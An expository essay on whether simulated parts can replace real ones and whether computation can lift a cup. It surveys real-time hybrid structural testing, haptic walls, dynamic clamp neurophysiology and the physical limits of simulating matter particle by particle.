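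This response shows that the comparison was unfair, because the rock-lifter counted his muscles, his bones and the ground under his feet on his own side but allowed the computer only its tape. A whole robot can lift the rock just as a whole person can, but neither a computer nor a brain can lift it alone. We have to decide what each system includes before we compare what they do.

However, "you can't lift a rock either" is false of people, who can lift rocks even though their brains can't do it alone. The response shows only that a brain, like a computer, needs other equipment to lift anything, not that computation can exert a force by itself.

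A computer would need a transducer even if its only task were to do what the brain does for the arm. A signal in the spinal cord is a brief change in voltage that travels along a nerve fibre and can lead to a muscle contracting. A computer might store the correct time of every pulse to a thousandth of a second, but a list of times will not make a muscle contract. The computer would need electrodes to stimulate the nerves.

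Another participant objected that a Turing machine is an abstraction. If so, it can't lift a rock or warm a desk, and we should compare the person with a physical machine that follows the same rules. Someone could build one with a motorised reel that winds the tape 1 cm at each step. With a string from the reel to the cup, a program that took twenty steps in the right direction would raise the cup by 20 cm. The same program on a laptop would only change some memory cells. The program determines how far the reel turns, but lifting the cup requires a reel, a motor and a string.

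### The coffee cup in 2026

The forum argument reappeared in 2026 with a coffee cup instead of the rock. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a Google DeepMind paper, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation can simulate consciousness but cannot produce it. A critic replied online that the signals brains send through neurons can make muscles pick up a coffee cup. In a robot, an electrical signal can close a gripper. The critic concluded that robots which plan and act refute the claim that manipulating symbols can't affect the world.

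This would be a good answer to someone who thought that computers could not control motors, but Lerchner doesn't think that. He describes a robot's operation in three stages: sensors turn physical quantities into numbers, an algorithm manipulates the numbers, and motors turn the results back into physical forces. His "transduction fallacy" is the further assumption that manipulating these numbers can create a subject who experiences something. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) finds much the same argument in Searle's answer to the robot reply. Both Searle and Lerchner can watch a robot pick up a coffee cup without changing their minds. (The critic also treats the question of whether robots have inner experience as a separate one.)

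There is still disagreement about causes. Lerchner holds that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and that the meaning of the symbols plays no part. This seems right for the cup, because if the motor receives a certain current, the cup rises whether the numbers used to set that current describe a hand, a crane or nothing.

The program's physical form in the chip can still affect the cup, even if its meaning doesn't. Installing a different program changes the pattern of voltages in the chip, and a different pattern can leave the cup on the desk. A neuron's firing also depends on voltages and chemicals, so the argument about thresholds does not by itself distinguish robots from people in lifting things. To distinguish them, Lerchner needs his further claim about experience, that it is part of an organism's physical constitution.

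### A simulated arm and a simulated brain

Where we draw the boundary also determines how much work the transducers have to do. Suppose engineers replace a person's arm with a computer that simulates one. A real arm pushes on the cup with about 3 newtons. To match that force, the engineers have to add a motor, a supply of energy and a frame strong enough to take the load. These parts do the lifting that the muscles and bones used to do. The simulated muscles only calculate how hard to push, and the engineers may decide to leave them out.

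Now suppose they replace only the brain. A real brain never touches the cup, and the energy for the lift comes from fuel in the muscles. The new device has to stimulate the right nerves at the right times, as physiologists have done on a much smaller scale by connecting simulated nerve cells to living ones. The person's own arm then lifts the cup. SRI's excavator kit similarly replaces the driver, while the hydraulics still do the digging.

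The simulated brain therefore seems to come much closer to doing the original's job than the simulated arm does, partly because "the original's job" here means only moving the arm. A device could send the right pulses to the arm without doing other things a brain does, such as releasing hormones into the blood. It could also produce those pulses by a completely different internal process, and the cup would still rise. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which defends the possibility of conscious machines, warns that a device that preserves only external behaviour may lack the internal mechanism that matters for consciousness.

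## Have simulated parts ever replaced real ones?

Simulated parts have stood in for real ones in laboratories since at least the early 1990s. Engineers test real dampers in mostly simulated buildings, people press real handles against simulated walls, and physiologists add simulated ion channels to living neurons. In each case, a sensor measures the physical part, a computer calculates how the missing part would respond, and a transducer applies that response as a force or a current. This loop has to run fast enough to apply each response at nearly the right time, and many of the failures come from delays.

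### Buildings that are partly computed

Earthquake engineers want to know how a whole building will behave, but constructing one just to shake it is usually too expensive. In *real-time hybrid simulation*, they build only the part they understand least and simulate the rest on a computer. The physical part is often a damper, which resists motion and turns the energy into heat, like a car's shock absorber.

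Ricles and Malik (2025), in *Hybrid Simulation 101 Short Course*, start from Newton's law for the whole building:

Mx'' + Cx' + R₁ + R₂ = F

Here x is how far each part of the building has moved, M is the mass, C is the building's own damping, and F is the load from the wind or the earthquake. R₁ is the resistance of the computed parts and R₂ is the resistance of the physical ones. The program can calculate R₁, but it has to get R₂ from the laboratory:

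1. The program calculates how far the building will have moved a few thousandths of a second later.
2. Hydraulic rams, called actuators, move the physical part by that distance.
3. Sensors measure how hard the physical part resists.
4. The program puts the measured force into the equation as R₂ and starts again.

Older tests of this kind ran the cycle slowly, so an earthquake lasting seconds could take far longer in the laboratory. Slow testing works for a steel beam, because its resistance depends mainly on how far it bends. It doesn't work for a damper, because its resistance depends on how fast it moves. At a hundredth of its real speed, a simple damper produces only a hundredth of the force.

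Nakashima, Kato and Takaoka therefore ran the cycle at full speed in *Development of real-time pseudo dynamic testing* (1992). Their controller corrected the actuator's position every 2 milliseconds, and they tested a structure with a viscous damper under both regular shaking and earthquake motion. They compared the results with the response of the test structure and with a later numerical analysis, and concluded that the method was accurate. Kobayashi and Tamura, in *Experimental Study on the Validity of Real-Time Hybrid Vibration Experiments*, compared hybrid tests with conventional shaking-table tests and also found the method valid.

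Later tests simulated much more of the building. Ricles and Malik describe work by Dong, Sause and Ricles on a three-storey office building with two kinds of steel frame. One kind resisted sideways movement through its stiff joints, and the other contained the dampers. In the first phase, the laboratory contained only a damped frame, built at 0.6 times full size. The computer simulated the stiff-jointed frame and the building's mass, using 296 degrees of freedom (independent ways for its parts to move) and a time step of about 2.9 milliseconds.

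The engineers checked the computed frame with a second phase of tests. They used a record of the 1994 Northridge earthquake, scaled up to a severity expected about once in 2,500 years. The peak displacements in the two phases differed by 2.1, 1.7 and 1.8 mm, or 6.8%, 2.7% and 2.1%. In the first phase, all the damage occurred in the computed frame, so the engineers could begin every test with an undamaged frame.

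Al-Subaihawi, Ricles and colleagues published a more recent test of a 40-storey building in 2024. The physical part was a single damper, and a computer simulated the rest of the building with 7,902 degrees of freedom. In a simulated 110 mph wind, the building's dampers reduced the peak acceleration of the roof by 35% in the north–south direction. In a simulated earthquake, they increased the peak sway between storeys by 20% in that direction, but the permanent sway was 48% smaller.

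The program also simulated the building's other dampers and revised its model of them during the test. *Experimental evaluation of unscented Kalman filter* (2025) compared hybrid tests that used this kind of updating with reference tests in which all the critical parts were physical. The updated simulations reproduced the response accurately despite an inaccurate numerical model, but differences in performance and errors in the model could make the method less effective.

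The same physical part can be used to test different structures. In *Large-scale real-time hybrid simulation*, Sause and colleagues used one 10-metre steel frame with a large damper to represent two different structures. The program sent the actuators different commands for each structure, so the forces on the steel also differed.

### How a late push adds energy

No actuator carries out a command instantly. *Delay differential-algebraic equations in real-time dynamic substructuring* (2020) therefore includes a delay in the equations for the whole test. According to *A novel real-time aeroelastic hybrid simulation system* (2025), which describes a similar method for wind tunnels, the delay acts as negative damping. Negative damping adds energy to a vibration instead of removing it.

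Suppose a laptop simulates only the 0.3 kg block from the earlier example, while a motor stretches a real spring with a stiffness of 30 newtons per metre. The laptop calculates where the block should be, the motor stretches the spring to match, and a sensor measures the spring's pull and sends the reading to the laptop. If the motor lags by a time τ, the spring's stretch is always what it should have been τ earlier.

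While the simulated block moves outwards, the real spring isn't stretched far enough, so it pulls back too weakly and the block slows down too little. While the block moves inwards, the spring is still stretched too far, so it pulls too strongly and the block speeds up too much. Both errors give the block extra energy. For a short delay, the equation of motion becomes approximately

mx'' − kτx' + kx = 0

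The middle term looks like friction with the wrong sign. The energy of the block's swing therefore grows each cycle, by about 88% with a delay of 10 milliseconds and about 6.5% with a delay of 1 millisecond.

The spring only returns the energy the motor puts into it, but by the time the laptop applies the spring's force to the simulated block, the block has already moved. As the simulated swing widens, the laptop makes the motor stretch the spring further, and the motor draws the extra energy from its power supply. If nobody stops the test, the real spring may break.

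In a building test, friction and dampers can absorb the extra energy if the delay is short enough. Because kτ is proportional to stiffness, the same delay does more harm with a stiff steel frame than with a soft spring. Engineers can compensate by predicting where the actuator should be and sending the command early. This works best when they know how long the delay will be, and some newer methods estimate it during the test.

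### Virtual walls

A *haptic* device lets someone feel a simulated object, usually through a handle attached to a motor. The standard test object is a virtual wall. A sensor measures the handle's position, and the program checks how far the handle has gone past the wall's surface, if at all. The program multiplies that distance by the wall's stiffness, and the motor pushes back with the resulting force until the next measurement. *Delay Bound Relaxation with Deep Learning-based Haptic Estimation for Tactile Internet* (2025) gives the usual rate as 1,000 measurements a second.

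Even with a perfect sensor and a motor that responds instantly, a virtual wall can give out more energy than it takes in. Gillespie and Cutkosky (1996) explain in *Stable User-Specific Haptic Rendering of the Virtual Wall* that a person can extract energy from it by pushing on it and letting go.

Suppose the wall has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and you push the handle in at 10 cm per second. The handle moves 0.1 mm in the millisecond between measurements. A real spring's resistance would rise smoothly by 0.1 newtons, but the motor's force still matches the last measured position, so on the way in it is too weak by an average of 0.05 newtons. On the way out, the last measured position is deeper than the handle's actual position, so the force is too strong by the same average amount.

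If you push the handle in by 5 mm and let it out at the same speed, you do 12.25 millijoules of work on the wall and it does 12.75 millijoules of work on you. An ideal spring would have taken in and returned 12.5 millijoules. The wall returns 0.5 millijoules more than it took in, and this extra energy comes from the motor's power supply.

Friction can absorb this energy. A handle with physical damping b resists movement with a force of b times its speed. Over the 10 mm there and back, this friction absorbs 0.5 millijoules when b is 0.5 newton-seconds per metre. A faster push would increase the extra energy and the frictional loss by the same factor, so the damping needed doesn't depend on the speed.

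Weir and Colgate, in *Stability of Haptic Displays*, give the general condition, which Colgate and Schenkel derived in 1997:

b > KT/2 + |B|

K is the wall's stiffness, T is the time between measurements, and B is any damping that the program simulates. With K = 1,000 N/m, T = 1 ms and B = 0, the damping b must exceed 0.5 N·s/m, as in the example. The first term, KT/2, is the negative damping caused by delay, as with an actuator. The motor holds each force for one interval, so the force is on average half an interval old, and the delay τ is T/2.

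Simulated damping makes the condition harder to meet because the program has to estimate the handle's speed from its last two positions, and that estimate is slightly out of date. If the handle vibrates so quickly that it reverses direction between measurements, the simulated damper responds to the previous direction and pushes the handle along instead of slowing it down. Weir and Colgate conclude that simulated damping can't replace physical damping in the mechanism. A designer can simulate a very sticky wall only if the device contains enough real friction.

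*A New Expression for the Passivity Bound* (Roberts, Moore and Colgate, 2024) gave a more rigorous proof of the underlying theorem and extended it to delays. If the force arrives one interval late and B is zero, the device needs three times as much physical damping as it would without the delay. For the wall in the example, b would have to exceed 1.5 N·s/m.

### What happens when the damping is too low

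Gillespie and Cutkosky demonstrated the problem with a simulated ball bouncing on an elastic floor. The floor had a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and responded to the ball's position only every hundredth of a second. By the formula, it needed damping of more than 25 N·s/m, but they gave it none, and the ball bounced higher and higher.

With a real handle, the usual result is a vibration of about 10 to 50 cycles a second, according to Gillespie and Cutkosky. The same wall may vibrate under one person's finger and stay steady under another's, because fingers absorb energy too. Colgate's condition is strict because it has to guarantee stability for anyone who doesn't add energy of their own at these frequencies.

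In *Increasing the Impedance Range of a Haptic Display by Adding Electrical Damping* (2005), Mehling, Colgate and Peshkin tested physical damping on a motor with a 15 cm crank handle. They connected a resistor and a capacitor across the motor, so that rapid movement of the handle generated a current that lost energy as heat in the resistor. The circuit had little effect below about 2.6 vibrations per second, so people could still move the handle freely.

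To avoid differences in grip, they let the motor drive the handle into the virtual wall without anyone holding it. A wall passed if the handle came to rest and failed if it kept oscillating noticeably. They tried many combinations of simulated stiffness and damping with no added electrical damping, then with 0.00755 and 0.0151 newton-metre-seconds per radian. The added damping greatly increased the range of walls that passed. The limit varied between trials, especially at the highest damping, but by much less than the improvement.

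Other methods involve different compromises. In a robot experiment, *Desired Impedance Allocation for Robotic Systems* (2025) raised the greatest usable stiffness of a simulated wall from 3,000 to 10,000 newtons per metre by making the robot respond as if it had 19 kg of inertia. At the higher stiffness, pressing with 10 newtons still moves the surface by 1 mm, which is a lot for a wall. Anyone who pushes harder than the motor's maximum force will go through the simulated wall.

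A virtual wall doesn't have to match a real one to convince a person. *Delay Bound Relaxation with Deep Learning-based Haptic Estimation for Tactile Internet* uses 10% as the smallest difference in a signal that people notice. In some tasks, this threshold lets engineers leave out up to 90% of the updates sent between a person and a remote robot. But Weir and Colgate point out that people are extremely sensitive to vibrations of 100 to 1,000 cycles per second. A tiny buzz therefore spoils a virtual wall that may otherwise feel fine despite being 5% too soft.

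### Computed ion channels in living neurons

A neuron's voltage changes when ion channels, pores in its membrane, let charged atoms in or out. In the *dynamic clamp*, a computer calculates the current that a set of channels would carry, and an electrode injects that current into a living cell. Sharp and colleagues introduced the technique in 1993, as did Robinson and Kawai.

*The background sodium leak channel NALCN is a major controlling factor* describes the loop for cells from the pituitary gland. An electrode measures the cell's voltage V. The computer then calculates the current from

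I = g(V − E)

where g is the conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through the channels, and E is the voltage at which the current would stop. Finally, the equipment injects the current, the voltage changes, and the computer measures it again.

Suppose E is zero and g is 0.1 nanosiemens. At −60 millivolts, the computer sends 6 picoamperes of positive current into the cell. If the voltage then rises to −40 millivolts, it sends only 4. The current through real channels also changes with the cell's voltage, whereas a fixed current would stay at 6 picoamperes.

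Researchers can also block a neuron's real channels and replace them with computed ones. *Sodium channels implement a molecular leaky integrator that detects action potentials* reports such an experiment with sodium channels, which produce the rapid rise in voltage when many neurons fire. The researchers blocked the neurons' own sodium channels with the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin. A computer then supplied the missing sodium conductance, updating it 50,000 times a second, or about 50 times during each pulse, which lasts roughly a millisecond.

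In one of these experiments, the researchers also injected a steady current of at most 40 picoamperes to make the cells fire. Stronger currents consistently caused *depolarisation block*, in which the voltage stays too high for the neuron to keep firing. So a cell with a computed channel in place of a real one can still fail to fire if the rest of its input is wrong.

The same loop can replace a neuron's inputs from other cells. *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* did this for neurons in the retina, using one computed conductance for signals that encourage firing and another for signals that suppress it, with an update every 25 microseconds. The researchers had to scale both conductances for each cell because the cells had different electrical resistances, so an input that suited one would have been too strong or too weak for another.

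The electrode often causes measurement errors. If it has a resistance of 50 megohms, for example, injecting 200 picoamperes through it changes the measured voltage by 10 millivolts, even if the neuron's own voltage hasn't changed. The computer then treats this error as a change in the neuron's voltage, and the current it injects in response can make the error worse. *Corticothalamic Synaptic Noise as a Mechanism for Selective Attention in Thalamic Neurons* describes a method that removes the electrode's noise from the recording in real time.

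### Electronic neurons in a lobster circuit

Some researchers have replaced whole neurons. In lobsters, a small group of nerve cells produces the regular rhythm that moves part of the stomach. Szűcs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, connected electronic neurons to living ones from a crustacean. These electronic neurons are analogue circuits whose voltages rise and fall like a real neuron's. They change continuously instead of calculating in steps, so they don't have the virtual wall's problem of holding an old force between measurements.

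The year before, the University of California, San Diego, where the team worked, reported that the researchers had removed crucial neurons from the lobster circuit and the remaining ones had begun to oscillate abnormally (UCSD, 1999). When the researchers added an electronic neuron, the whole network returned to its normal rhythm. The physicist Henry Abarbanel said, "We've created lobster 'epilepsy' and then cured it."

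This is better evidence of replacement than adding a neuron to a healthy circuit would be, because the researchers first showed that the circuit malfunctioned without the missing cells. But they judged success by the network's rhythm, which an electronic neuron could restore without taking in nutrients or making proteins as the original did. The team planned to replace the remaining neurons one by one, much as philosophers have imagined doing with a whole brain.

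Later work used computed connections as well as artificial neurons. In *Robust microcircuit synchronization by inhibitory connections*, Szűcs, Huerta and colleagues (2009) used artificial synapses to join rhythm-producing circuits taken from two lobsters. (A synapse is a connection through which one neuron affects another.) The circuits could then influence each other even though no living tissue connected them.

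Living neurons change over time, which makes them hard to pair with simulated ones. *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* describes circuits in which one living neuron and one simulated neuron inhibited each other. When either fired, the computer calculated the effect on the other, updating 10,000 times a second. Slow changes in the living neuron's natural rhythm made the timing between the two drift gradually or shift abruptly. Perhaps for similar reasons, Reyes-Sanchez, Amaducci and colleagues (2023), in *Automatized offline and online exploration to achieve a target dynamics*, developed an automatic search for settings that make a mixed circuit behave as intended.

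This kind of setup is also difficult to scale up. According to *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, it was limited to one or a few living neurons because it used electrodes inside the cells. These electrodes measure a cell's voltage very sensitively, but each cell needs its own.

### Which effects do the substitutes reproduce?

These machines are real examples of the first four steps of the cup argument. A computed frame tracks how a steel frame would move, and the damper beside it receives nearly the same push as it would in a complete building. The substitute therefore has approximate boundary equivalence if the loop is fast enough and the actuators have enough strength and energy. The actuators supply the push, as the motor and the electrode do in the other experiments.

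The simulated part is equivalent to a real one only where the engineers put a transducer. The damper's mounting moves as if a steel frame were attached to it, but the rest of the frame isn't physically there. When the computed frame bends permanently, no steel bends, and the laboratory floor doesn't carry the frame's weight. The engineers could add more actuators to reproduce some of these effects, but each effect would need its own equipment.

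A real sodium channel lets sodium into the cell, but the dynamic clamp's electrode supplies the right amount of charge without necessarily supplying any sodium. This may not matter for a single pulse. It matters more for calcium channels, because calcium sets off chemical reactions inside the cell that an equal charge from an electrode would not. A computed calcium channel can therefore match a real one electrically without replacing it.

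None of these simulations works at the level of particles. In a real neuron, a sodium current of 40 picoamperes brings in about 250,000 ions every millisecond. The computer calculates one current for all the channels together, without calculating the path of any ion, and the electrode injects that current.

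## Could a machine copy the interactions of every particle?

A computed ion channel can replace a real one because physiologists choose one effect to reproduce, the current, and deliver it through an electrode. The machine in the cup argument is supposed to preserve the interactions of all the particles, so nobody would have to choose which effects to reproduce. Someone might try to build it by computing what every particle does, or by replacing every particle with something that acts on its neighbours in the same way.

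### How long would one second take?

If the cup holds 300 g of water, the water alone, without the cup itself, the hand or the air, contains about 10^25 molecules, or 3 × 10^25 atoms. The usual way to simulate moving atoms is *molecular dynamics*, which treats each atom as a small body with a position and a velocity. At every step, the program calculates the force on each atom from the atoms around it, then moves every atom slightly. The steps have to be about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) long, because a hydrogen atom in water vibrates about once every ten femtoseconds. Simulating one second therefore takes 10^15 steps, or about 3 × 10^40 updates of individual atoms.

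*Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.34 trillion atoms of an iron–germanium compound on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Those atoms make a block about 3 micrometres long, and the water in the cup has 22 trillion times as many. In a test on liquid water, the program performed 6.77 × 10^10 atom updates a second using the whole machine. At that speed, simulating one second of the water in the cup would take about 1.4 × 10^22 years, or a trillion times the age of the universe.

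Adding processors helps only up to a point, because the atoms can be divided among them but each step has to wait for the one before it. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) tested a widely used molecular dynamics program on several of the world's fastest computers. With two common models of the forces, the program reached about 1,000 steps a second for any number of atoms, given enough processors. At that rate, the 10^15 steps needed to simulate one second would take about 32,000 years. With a third model, which lets chemical bonds form and break, no machine managed more than 100 steps a second. Even an unlimited number of these processors would therefore be too slow for the simulation to control a motor.

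The computer would also be much bigger than the cup. Each atom's position and velocity take six numbers to record, or 384 bits at the usual 64 bits per number. Even if engineers could store each bit in a single atom, the memory would need 384 times as many atoms as the water.

Some simulations include more atoms by leaving out most of what the atoms do. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes *kinetic Monte Carlo* simulations of up to a quadrillion atoms. Researchers use this method to study how the steel in nuclear reactors becomes brittle. The program repeatedly picks an atom to jump to a neighbouring site, using the probability of each possible jump, and doesn't follow each atom's vibrations. The record simulations cover only about 100,000 cubic micrometres, a cube less than a twentieth of a millimetre wide, and simulating one year of the steel's life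 would take about 30 years. The method is useful for predicting damage, but a list of jumps doesn't include how hard the steel presses on whatever touches it.

### Why electrons are harder than atoms

Molecular dynamics can treat atoms as balls because researchers have already worked out the forces between them, at least approximately. Those forces come mainly from electrons, and electrons don't have definite positions and velocities that a program could list.

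A quantum particle with two possible levels, 0 and 1, needs two numbers called *amplitudes*, which determine the probability of finding it in each level. Two such particles need four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, because in general we can't describe each particle separately. Every additional particle doubles the number, so 300 particles need 2^300 amplitudes, or about 2 × 10^90, which is billions for every atom in the observable universe.

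De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) show in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* how soon memory becomes a problem. A *qubit* is a two-level quantum system used for computing. At the usual precision, the amplitudes for 50 qubits need about 18 million gigabytes. The team had access to only an eighth of that on the supercomputer, so they had to store each amplitude in 2 bytes instead of 16, which generally makes the results less precise. A 51st qubit would double the memory needed.

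Programs can simulate more qubits when the problem's structure simplifies the calculation. In October 2026, NVIDIA announced a 104-qubit simulation of one procedure for making quantum computers resist errors. De Raedt and colleagues' program can't use such shortcuts because it must handle any sequence of operations.

The electrons in ordinary matter have many more than two possible states. If we divide the space around a single water molecule into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points, one electron needs a million amplitudes, and the molecule's ten electrons together need about a million multiplied by itself ten times, or 10^60. (The electrons are identical, so many of these amplitudes repeat each other, but removing the repeats still leaves more than 10^53.)

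### How physicists avoid the long list

Physicists can calculate useful properties of water without writing down 10^60 numbers. *Density functional theory* replaces the ten-electron problem with ten one-electron problems, in which each electron moves through the average effect of the others. Describing our molecule then takes about 10 million numbers. In principle this method could give the exact energy, but nobody knows the exact formula for one of its terms, so all real calculations approximate that term.

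The computing work needed for an ordinary calculation of this kind grows with the cube of the number of atoms. In *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the work grow only in proportion to the number of atoms, using the fact that distant atoms hardly affect the electrons in one place. Their program divides the material into small regions, adds a margin around each, and solves them separately. It handled 200 million silicon atoms, enough to fill a cube about 0.16 micrometres across. But it calculated the state that the electrons settle into when the atoms stay still, and simulating a hand lifting a cup would also require calculating how the atoms move.

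In *Multiscale light-matter dynamics in quantum materials*, Razakh, Pennycook and colleagues (2025) simulated 15.4 million moving electrons in steps of about a billionth of a billionth of a second. With 60,000 graphics processors, each step took about a tenth of a microsecond per electron. The cup's water has 10^26 electrons, and simulating one second would require 10^18 steps. At that rate, the simulation would take more than 10^29 years, even with the approximations.

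The size of the full list doesn't always show how hard a question is. A cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms helps certain bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia. A standard model of it has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, each of which can hold two electrons, so there are more than 10^35 possible arrangements. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) estimated the cluster's lowest energy accurately enough for predicting chemical reactions. The estimate relied on extrapolations, and better calculations could remove their uncertainty. According to Eurasia Review's *Seven Iron Atoms And The Real Test Of Quantum Advantage* (2026), another team estimated the lowest energy of the same model in 105 minutes on LineShine. A lowest energy is a single number, while copying every interaction would require knowing how the whole state changes over time.

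### What Feynman and Deutsch proposed

In a May 1981 lecture, published in 1982, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested getting around the problem by building the computer itself from quantum parts. *Feynman's "Simulating Physics with Computers"* (2024) recounts that he started from the observation that nature is quantum and used counting arguments like the ones above. In such a computer, 300 two-level particles can represent 300 others without anyone writing down 2^300 amplitudes.

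We can't read out all of the amplitudes. Measuring 300 qubits gives 300 zeros and ones, and the measurement destroys the state. To estimate a probability, we have to prepare and measure the state many times.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) turned the idea into the general principle that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every physical system that could be realised with finite means. He pointed out that classical physics and an ordinary Turing machine together do not satisfy this principle, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine works in separate steps. He therefore described a quantum version of the machine.

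Quantum computers still do only part of the calculation in large simulations. Cleveland Clinic, RIKEN and IBM (2026) announced a model of a protein with 12,635 atoms. They used up to 94 qubits for parts of the calculation and ordinary supercomputers to combine the results. Even a quantum computer that simulated the whole hand perfectly would need a motor to lift a real cup.

### Particles that won't go on a grid

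Deutsch's principle could also turn out to be false. The undated essay *QUANTIZED* reports that the physicist John Preskill and his collaborators had worked out how to simulate simplified versions of the Standard Model, but not the full theory. The Standard Model describes all known particles and every force except gravity. The essay calls the case of general relativity "murkier" because that theory allows singularities that physicists don't fully understand.

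The Standard Model is hard to simulate partly because it includes *chiral* particles, which come in left-handed and right-handed forms. If the particles have no mass, the two forms spin around their direction of travel like left-handed and right-handed screws. The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, acts on left-handed electrons but not on right-handed ones. To compute with such a theory, physicists usually replace continuous space with a grid, which adds unwanted particles.

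The problem already appears in one dimension, where the two kinds are particles that move right and particles that move left. In suitable units, a massless particle that only moves right has energy E = p, where p is its momentum. A particle's momentum determines its wavelength, and on a grid with spacing a, two waves whose momenta differ by 2π/a have the same values at every grid point. They are therefore the same wave, so the energy has to return to its starting value when p increases by 2π/a. The simplest formula that does this is

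E = sin(pa)/a

Near p = 0, the grid's energy curve is almost the same as E = p. But the curve has to come down, and it crosses zero at p = π/a with the opposite slope. The slope gives the particle's velocity, so the grid also contains a particle that moves left. A finer grid doesn't remove this second particle, because there is always a crossing at π/a.

Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that many formulas share this problem. Under broad assumptions, including that each grid point directly affects only nearby points, left-handed and right-handed particles appear on a three-dimensional grid in equal numbers. Physicists have found good ways to avoid the problem for the strong force, which acts on both kinds alike. They have several proposals for the weak force but no generally accepted method that covers the whole Standard Model.

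The weak force has almost no effect on a hand lifting a cup, so this wouldn't stop anyone from simulating the lift. It matters more for Mark O'Brien's assumption that computers can simulate any physical process to any desired precision. That assumption is a reasonable guess about physics, but nobody has proved it.

### Which limits would a better computer remove?

The running times are only a practical limit, because no known physical law requires the calculation to take 10^22 years. Energy is a more serious problem. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. If each of the 3 × 10^40 atom updates erased one bit, simulating one second would use about 9 × 10^19 joules, roughly what humanity uses in seven weeks. The lift itself takes 0.59 joules. The energy requirement may also be only a practical limit,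 because a computer that never erased information could in theory avoid releasing this heat.

The memory needed to store an exact quantum state is also, strictly speaking, only a practical limit, because an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could calculate anything a quantum computer can. But engineers could not build a computer with more parts than the universe has atoms.

Quantum mechanics prevents other kinds of copying. To simulate a particular cup exactly, we would have to find out its exact state, but measuring the cup changes that state. A theorem from 1982 also rules out any process that copies an unknown quantum state while leaving the original intact. Some events are also random, as far as anyone knows. A simulation can give the right chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next minute, but it can match the actual moment of decay only by luck.

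### Chaos in a cup of water

Suppose a simulation started with every atom's position known to 16 digits. Each time water molecules collide, any small error in their positions grows. If errors grow tenfold every picosecond (a trillionth of a second), a realistic order of magnitude for a liquid, all 16 digits are useless after 16 picoseconds. The positions of the simulated molecules then match the real ones no better than those in any other cup of water at the same temperature.

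More precise numbers would delay this, but each extra digit adds only one picosecond. To follow the molecules for a second, we would need about a trillion digits for each coordinate. We would also have to include every outside influence, because even the slight disturbance from a passing lorry would grow in the same way.

The cup's height hardly depends on any of this. The water weighs the same wherever its molecules are, and random differences among 3 × 10^25 atoms largely cancel out, typically leaving an effect of about one part in 5 trillion. A simulation can therefore have every molecule in the wrong place and still predict the lift correctly. Simulators normally aim for this *statistical* agreement, in which temperatures, pressures and the probabilities of events are correct.

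Statistical agreement isn't enough to predict everything. If the cup contains a die instead of water and someone shakes it for long enough, a good simulation will show a six one time in six, but it won't reliably show the number that comes up on the desk. Chaos would also soon stop even the best simulation from tracking the target's individual particles, but the lift in the cup argument wouldn't require copying them one by one.

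### Replacing an electron with a muon

We could try to replace the particles instead of computing them. The *muon* looks like a good substitute for the electron. It has the same spin and charge, so the electric force on it is just as strong. It is about 207 times as heavy, and it decays after about two millionths of a second on average, but we can ignore the decay for now.

The extra mass already causes trouble. The size of an orbit around a nucleus is inversely proportional to the mass of the orbiting particle, so a muon's orbit is about 207 times smaller than an electron's. If we could replace every electron in a 10 cm cup with a muon, the cup would shrink to about half a millimetre. (It would not be safe to drink from, because nuclei that close together can fuse.)

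Replacing just one electron causes a different problem. A carbon atom has six electrons, and two of them fill the lowest energy level, so another electron would have to stay in a higher one. But when a carbon atom captures a slowed muon, the two electrons don't keep the muon out of its own lowest level. It drops there level by level, giving off X-rays. The muon then sits so close to the nucleus that it cancels one unit of the nucleus's charge, so the remaining electrons behave as if they belonged to boron, the element before carbon.

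The muon can do this because the *exclusion principle*, which prevents two electrons from being in the same state, applies only to identical particles. When two electrons swap places, the amplitude for the pair has to change sign. If one electron is in state a and the other is in state b, the amplitude is, apart from a constant,

a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)

where 1 and 2 stand for the positions and spins of the two particles. If both electrons are in state a, this becomes a(1)a(2) − a(1)a(2), which is zero, so the chance of finding them like that is zero too. No such rule applies to an electron and a muon. Their amplitude can simply be a(1)a(2).

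### Why a hand doesn't pass through a cup

The exclusion principle is part of the reason you can pick things up. When your fingertip touches a cup, the electrons in the two surfaces start to overlap. They can't all occupy the same low-energy states, so pushing the surfaces closer forces some of them into higher-energy states. This takes energy, so the surfaces resist the push, and you feel that resistance as the cup's hardness. Electrical repulsion also contributes to it.

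In 1967, Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved that the Pauli exclusion principle is enough to keep ordinary matter from collapsing. Dyson also showed that if neither electrons nor nuclei obeyed it, putting two everyday objects together would release energy comparable to a nuclear explosion.

A hypothetical particle could substitute for the electron better than the muon does. It would have exactly the electron's mass, charge and spin, would never decay, and would differ only in some small property that makes it a different kind of particle. If these particles replaced every electron in a person's hand, they would be identical to each other, so they would exclude each other as electrons do, and the inside of the hand would work as before.

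This hand has the same structure as the original, but it behaves differently when it touches the cup, because its twins and the cup's ordinary electrons don't exclude each other. An orbital that used to hold at most two electrons can now hold two twins as well, so particles from the fingertip can drop into levels that were already full. The atoms at the surface would probably rearrange themselves and release energy, and the finger would react with the cup instead of gripping it.

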